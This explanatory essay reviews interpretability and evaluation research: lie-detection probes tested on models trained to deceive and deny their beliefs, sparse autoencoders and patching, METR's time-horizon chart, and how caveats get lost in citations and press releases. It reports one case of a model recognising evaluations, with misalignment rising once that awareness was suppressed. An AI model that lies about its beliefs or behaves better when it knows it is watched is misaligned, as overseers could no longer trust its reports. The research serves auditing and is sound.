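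Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine endings, and its written reasoning attributed them to the user's gender. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The translation and the reasoning are good evidence that it held the belief. Cooney and colleagues looked for similar evidence in seven existing families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little for most of them. Some earlier tests may therefore have counted statements as lies that the models believed or had merely learned to repeat.

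The team tested two activation probes and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where chance is 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the three methods had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. When the models had been trained to lie, the 2025 probe and the probability method fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activations after asking the model whether it lied, scored 0.65. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favoured it because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

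Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a different method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They retrained whole models to say whether they had lied, and the AUROC was 0.95 on types of lie included in the training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on one kind of denied ability worked on another, which suggests that they had learned what such denials look like. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another AI model checked them using more information.

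*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one family of models detected deception in two others, and that probes transferred between languages. The prompts that called for lies were longer than the honest ones, but the transfer between languages remained after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. These results make a shared signal for prompted deception more plausible, but the UK institute's results suggest that the signal may be weak or absent when a model has learned to lie in training.

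Auditors can test part of this directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on cases where a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. It then scores them on other types of lies to see whether they detect lying in general.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far too unreliable to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with 95 per cent confidence. They think a detector could still be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. An auditor could use its alarms to decide which conversations to read first.

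## Do claims about features and circuits go beyond their evidence?

A probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders and activation patching seem to offer more, because an autoencoder lists concepts that a model may contain and patching traces the parts that carry out a task. Both provide real evidence, but researchers often describe it with phrases such as "the model represents deception" or "the circuit for this task", which imply that the researchers have found the model's own concepts or its only way of doing the task.

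### From activations to labelled features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore assume that each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to find such directions. It turns the activations at one layer, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. From z it then builds an approximate copy of the activations, x̂. Training minimises

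‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z),

where λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each number in z has its own direction, which researchers call a feature. To label it, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They often test the label by having a language model use it to predict which other words activate the feature.

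A good score on this test shows that the label predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues class this as evidence of association, the weakest of their three levels. A good score doesn't show that the model uses the feature, or that another autoencoder would divide up the same activations in the same way.

### From patching to a circuit

Activation patching tests what happens when researchers change part of a model. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can repeat this for many components to assemble a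 circuit, a set of parts that together seem to perform a task.

In a well-known study, Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences that contain two names. One such sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". In their account, one group of attention heads signals the position of the repeated name, "John", and later heads use this signal to attend to "Mary" instead and copy it.

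Patching shows that these parts can change the answer on the prompts tested but, as with refusal, it doesn't rule out that other parts can too. It can also miss a part that matters, because backup components sometimes take over when a researcher disables that part.

### Labelled features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control that some saliency maps had failed. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict which words activated those features. In the largest model, the scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and random networks. Only a further control, which gave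 each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, scored near chance.

A random network still responds consistently to a given word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on that word. Such a feature is easy to label but gives little information about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones, a difference the standard score had missed. In their limitations section, they say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

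Some of the method's builders, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, had run this control comparison in 2023 on models with a single layer, and the label scores separated trained models from random ones well. Heap and colleagues likewise found a clearer gap in small models than in large ones. The reassuring single-layer result didn't carry over to the much larger models that researchers went on to study.

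In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed some parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and were about as good for editing facts in the model. This is weaker evidence against normal autoencoders than it seems, because one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start.

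Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. They tested how many of these features four autoencoder designs could recover. All four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent, so failure isn't inevitable. But researchers studying a real model don't have a list of its true features, and they can't tell from the reconstruction alone how many they have missed.

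### Features that depend on the autoencoder's size

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might identify a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why a larger one might instead learn combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features and represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". Training penalises the total strength of the active features, multiplied by λ, so if each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A larger autoencoder could learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles, the single "blue square" feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both autoencoders reproduce the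 activations perfectly, but training favours the nine combinations over the model's six original concepts.

Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. One autoencoder had 1,536 features, and 657 of them had no close match in a smaller one with 768 features. For example, the larger autoencoder had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller one had nothing similar. Adding unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its copy of the activations, which suggests that it had missed real information.

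They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a much larger one, to test whether the larger one's features would split into smaller parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts did not fully replace the original features, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

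Bricken and colleagues published early evidence of this problem alongside their conjecture. They reported that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they still think the method can be useful if researchers choose a size that suits the task. But an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception, because an autoencoder of a different size might have contained that feature.

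### A patch that creates a new route

Researchers can also patch a single direction within a component, often after a computer search for the one that changes the answer most. Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that outputs its input to show how this can mislead. The network has three internal units, and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The first and third units copy the input and the second is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through h₃.

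Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1 and patches in values from a run on input 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, just as it would if this direction carried the input. But h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is normally inactive. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, creating a route that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

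Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2. Patching one direction in a layer removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, such as "Mary". Yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer. When Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the patch removed 13.5 per cent of the preference.

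Some of the researchers who had developed the search method objected within months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to h₃, the unit that does carry the signal. Removing the part of that direction with no effect on the output reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject h₃. They also noted that the GPT-2 patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. In their view, the effect reflects how the network is arranged and should not be called an illusion.

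Their example is a good reason not to rely on that check alone, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the result for one direction and the result for the whole layer. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues doubt that this happens as widely as their results would require. Even if the signals do cancel out, someone who read only the 46.7 per cent figure would think the layer normally helps the model choose a name.

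Makelov and colleagues say in their abstract that their result doesn't make patching unsuitable for interpretability, and they give an example where it worked. They searched for a direction in the combined output of all the layers up to that point, where Wang and colleagues' account predicted the position signal would be. Patching that direction made the model choose the wrong name 74.8 per cent of the time, and most of the effect survived the check.

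### How strongly do papers word their claims?

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026 to see how often the wording went further than the method. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted the claims and rated each one's method and wording separately on the three levels of evidence. "Correlates with" counted as the weakest wording, "mediates" as stronger, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the strongest. Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the method supported. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because a paper used patching and then wrote about "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

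The exact figure depends heavily on which model does the rating. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, rated the same claims with a fixed prompt. DeepSeek V3 rated 34 per cent of the claims as too strong, and Mistral Large rated 66 per cent as too strong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the seven models was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. People wrote the definitions and reviewed the worked examples, and 43 of the claims were checked against the original papers, but no panel of human experts rated the full set. Joshi and colleagues warn that the models may agree partly because they learned from the same papers.

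The rules also made strong ratings more likely. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted the same whether or not the paper later said that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that depended only on such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0 per cent.

They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology, since researchers often write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can decode something. Their own appendix uses the word inconsistently, which supports this explanation. The rating rules treat "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, while the checklist for authors a few pages later gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the weakest. The survey didn't ask researchers what they meant, so it can't rule out that some intended the stronger claim. Either way, a reader from outside the field who doesn't know the convention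 could take the stronger meaning.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In patching, for example, a researcher has to assume that the patch doesn't open a normally unused route. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section setting out such assumptions. But their two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. The coders also agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions at all, with a score of 0.26 on a similar scale.

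A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included a search of the main text. None of the ten had a section dedicated to its assumptions either, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the result can't show how common the omission is. Lin and Liu want authors to disclose these assumptions whenever they make a causal claim.

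### Is it enough that the tool works?

Some researchers have stopped trying to settle what a model "really" represents. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Einstein and patching studies, set out this approach with his Google DeepMind team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They want researchers to judge their work by an objective task that stands in for the real goal. A good task is one where success would persuade the researchers that they had made progress towards that goal.

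The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress by how well they balanced accurate reconstruction with sparsity. It learned more from testing them on a concrete task. The team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false.

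The team says that a nearly complete account of a model still seems far out of reach, but that it can't rule one out and, despite its own change of direction, isn't asking others to stop trying. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, says that the field has generated "enormous hype" and that its most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Even with the "probably", a listener could come away with a bleaker view of the field than the team's post gives.

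Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that also predict success there but predict failure on the real goal. They see the disappointing probes as an example, because good results on the training data didn't show which features would stay reliable on other data. The objection matters most when someone relies on a tool in an untested situation.

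The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. That is a good reason to distrust the original zero, whether or not the direction is the model's own concept of being tested. It is weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 per cent, because the direction may also carry something else, such as general caution, and removing that could also make the model behave worse.

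## How was a well-known measure of AI progress misread?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judges how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. Its chart of models' "time horizons", one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, shows the length of task that each model can complete with about a 50% success rate. Many readers have taken it to show how long AI can work alone or how soon it will replace people, neither of which METR measured. Others have used the chart's limits to dismiss it, although the evidence that time horizons are growing fast is much stronger than the evidence for any one model's score.

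### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software and research work. One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded.

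AI models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. It has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 12-minute task, a 50 per cent chance with a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance with a five-hour task. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which Kwa and colleagues found to be about a fifth of the usual horizon.

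A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

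In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### The limits in the 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues stated the main limits near the front of their paper. In the abstract, they forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, provided their results generalised to real software work. In the introduction, they reported that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, and that they couldn't rule out a slower trend for the work of software engineers. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the engineers who maintained it, so a one-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

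The shortest descriptions of the work were less precise. The original title didn't mention software, though the paper is now listed as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a summary on METR's website that proposes measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". That sentence leaves out both software and the 50 per cent success rate. The summary limits its forecast to software tasks, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have missed this.

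### What readers made of the chart

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. In the example above, doubling the model's horizon to two hours raises its chance of completing a one-hour task from 50 to 65 per cent, which few people would call twice as good. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of teaching material, states that the best systems "can reliably complete" tasks of up to about five hours, but a time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time.

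The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists used the chart to claim that machines would soon do most of what a skilled person can, while people worried about safety used it as evidence that catastrophe was approaching. Some chief executives changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The Star points out that the chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. That year, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that "people are reading too much into the graph".

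Forecasters also relied on METR's benchmark. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the data constrain forecasts only loosely. Changing the setting in the project's model for how much easier each doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

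### Corrections from one of the authors

That example comes from a note correcting common misreadings, which one of the 2025 paper's main authors published through METR in January 2026. A horizon of five hours means that a model has about an even chance of completing work that would take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for that long. When it succeeds, it is usually much faster than a person. A manager also can't safely hand over everything shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

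The author also thought people overstated the precision of the scores. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing a new random selection from its tasks and recalculating the horizon each time. The results varied so much partly because the suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

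Later that month, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Some of the scores changed considerably:

| Model | Horizon with old tasks, in minutes | Horizon with new tasks, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
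| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old scores for the earliest models. The choice of tasks therefore affects how fast recent progress appears, much as the number of topics affected how fast coverage of the economy seemed to grow in the newspaper example.

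### Other kinds of work

A model's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what they saw. According to the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

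Even within software, the tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a computer can score the result, whereas a working programmer has to deal with colleagues, half-remembered decisions and unwritten goals. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

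Research also involves judgement that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on tests that METR added in November 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

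### Are the human times reliable?

Witkin objects to the measurements themselves. METR based its human times on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task by Witkin's estimate. It recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin also checked 35 of the 46 groups of longer tasks and found that 11 had public solutions, which models could have memorised during training.

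METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it has addressed some of these points elsewhere. It acknowledges on its website that its human times are probably too long, because the participants knew less about each project than someone who works on it every day. In the January note, the author defends METR's choices as reasonable and argues that consistency matters most. If every human time were ten times too long, horizons of one, two and four hours would really be 6, 12 and 24 minutes, but they would still double each time.

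Witkin replies that the error may not be the same for every task. If the one-hour time is right but the four-hour task really takes an expert two hours, what looks like two doublings is only one. The objection is sound and most serious for recent models, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The January note says that such errors would hardly affect a long-run trend covering a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, but it also cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

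ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human task times matter. METR had treated them as exact and ignored failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14 per cent, a much smaller effect than Witkin implied by calling that uncertainty "enormous". Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer, so METR's errors don't all exaggerate what AI can do. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

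A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

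### Dismissing the trend

Witkin uses some of METR's own caveats to argue that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the benchmark. For example, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin suggests making this the main result. That would be a useful correction for anyone who thought the models could already do most real software work. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves, so the low scores don't count against the trend.

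People who expected slower progress have also had to revise their forecasts. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take that estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

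By May, METR was warning on the chart's page that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, they found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they grow about sevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they double every seven months.

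Other benchmarks support the finding of rapid growth, though not METR's exact scores. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of about five months. It estimated a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on several measures around 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

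Data from inside AI companies give sceptics a better argument. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. For September 2026, an extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. The 26.7 hours was worked out from models' scores on a different index, not measured by METR, and a few months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to apply horizons from tidy tasks to everyday research.

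A time horizon doesn't directly measure AI's effect on a company's research. The January note explains that to estimate this effect, researchers would first need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured people's progress instead. The researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a program for training AI run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot covered only one task, and because everyone had an AI model, it can't show how much faster they worked than they would have without one.

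## At which step between paper and decision are caveats dropped?

METR stated the main limits of its time horizons in the abstract and introduction of its paper, yet many people repeated the chart's message without them. Studies have found that caveats can disappear when researchers write an abstract, when other researchers cite the paper, and when a press officer, journalist or chatbot summarises it. In health research, which has some of the best evidence on this, much of the exaggeration in the news is already in the university's press release.

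These studies measure different things, so they can't show at which step caveats are most often lost. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, so the percentages may not carry over to AI research, though the ways caveats get lost probably do.

### Inside the paper

A reader who stops at the abstract often gets a stronger claim than one who reads on. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and score from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion was the most cautious of the three in six of the journals, but not in the humanities and social science journals. Thelwall wanted to know how AI would interpret the articles, so the study used one model and didn't check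 whether people would agree with its scores.

AI papers seem to be getting more promotional. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted words that stress qualities such as novelty, importance and scale in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and it rose more slowly in papers from other fields. But a word count doesn't show whether the praise is deserved, since some methods are novel.

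*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICLR. Eight language models looked for supporting evidence in the rest of each paper and scored, from 0 to 1, how far each claim went beyond it. In one demonstration, the team reworded a claim without changing the evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

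Two human experts rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the software was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The scores are therefore a reasonable way to find passages to check, but a poor guide to how often AI papers overstate their results, because the team kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

Joshi and colleagues surveyed interpretability papers and found overly strong causal wording about as often in the body as in the abstract. Reading the whole paper may therefore protect readers less in that field than Thelwall's results suggest.

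### From one paper to the next

The sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Science in Action* (1987) that a claim's status depends on what later writers do with it. They can turn it into a fact by dropping its qualifying phrases, which he called modalities. Suppose a paper says, "In tests on two small models, Lee's team could read tense from the activations with a probe." The phrases about Lee, the probe and the two models show that somebody produced this result under particular conditions. A second paper says, "Language models represent tense (Lee)." A third begins, "Because language models represent tense", and cites nobody. Latour pointed out that critics can also add modalities, for example by writing "Lee claims".

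Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for one medical claim. Many papers said that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis and injures the muscle. Greenberg mapped all 242 PubMed papers that addressed the claim, and the 675 citations between them, and found three distortions. Papers rarely cited evidence against the claim, many repeated it without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. The same distortions appeared in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, sometimes to justify a request for money.

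The network contained 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, but the number of chains grows much faster than the amount of evidence. If one paper cites three others, and each of those cites the same three earlier papers, nine chains lead back to only three papers. A reader who follows several chains may think that several sources agree, when all the chains lead to the same few experiments.

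Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network of 72 studies on surgery to remove colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which the article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced the citations for two popular statistics back as far as they went. Some of the chains ended in documents that gave no source or did not make the claim. Case studies like these show that citation can create false authority, but not how often it does.

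In *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024) compared 3,347 claims in 89 psychology articles with the studies those articles cited. They judged that 81.2 per cent of the citations were accurate, 9.3 per cent left out important nuance, and 9.5 per cent misrepresented the study.

A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received opioids and had no history of addiction. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than a fifth mentioned that the patients were in hospital. One contained the claim that people in pain with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction causation". *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) opens with this example and cites work arguing that such citations contributed to the opioid epidemic.

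Chen and colleagues then studied citations on a far larger scale. Their software paired 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching result or conclusion in the cited paper and scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (the same claim). Most scores were around 3.5. Chen and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a miscitation, since a writer may legitimately summarise a result or mention only part of it.

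They also looked for a "telephone effect", named after the game of passing on a whispered message. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary, a later paper that had itself cited the claim. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low. In the abstract they say they "establish" the effect, but they matched the papers only by field and year, so papers that cite intermediaries may differ in other ways. The 0.06 difference is also very small on this scale.

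Chen and colleagues found higher scores when researchers cited work that was recent, free to read or in their own field. AI researchers mostly cite papers of this kind, so they may score better than average when they cite one another. Historians who cite papers on topic models, or medical researchers who cite papers on saliency maps, may score lower because they are citing work outside their own field.

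There is little direct evidence on citations in AI papers, and one attempt to provide it had to be corrected. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0 per cent of citations in AI survey papers could not be traced. A re-audit found that 13 of roughly 9,000 references were fabricated or probably fabricated. The original software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The corrected figure covers only whether the cited works exist, and a citation to a real paper can still leave out that paper's caveats.

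### Press releases and news

People often blame journalists for exaggerated science news. To test this, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). If a paper said that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, for example, a release saying that wine "can increase" the risk counted as an exaggeration.

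| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, about seven in ten news stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a press release that already exaggerated. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but much less. The true rates may be higher at every stage, because Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the paper and so did not count any that was already in it.

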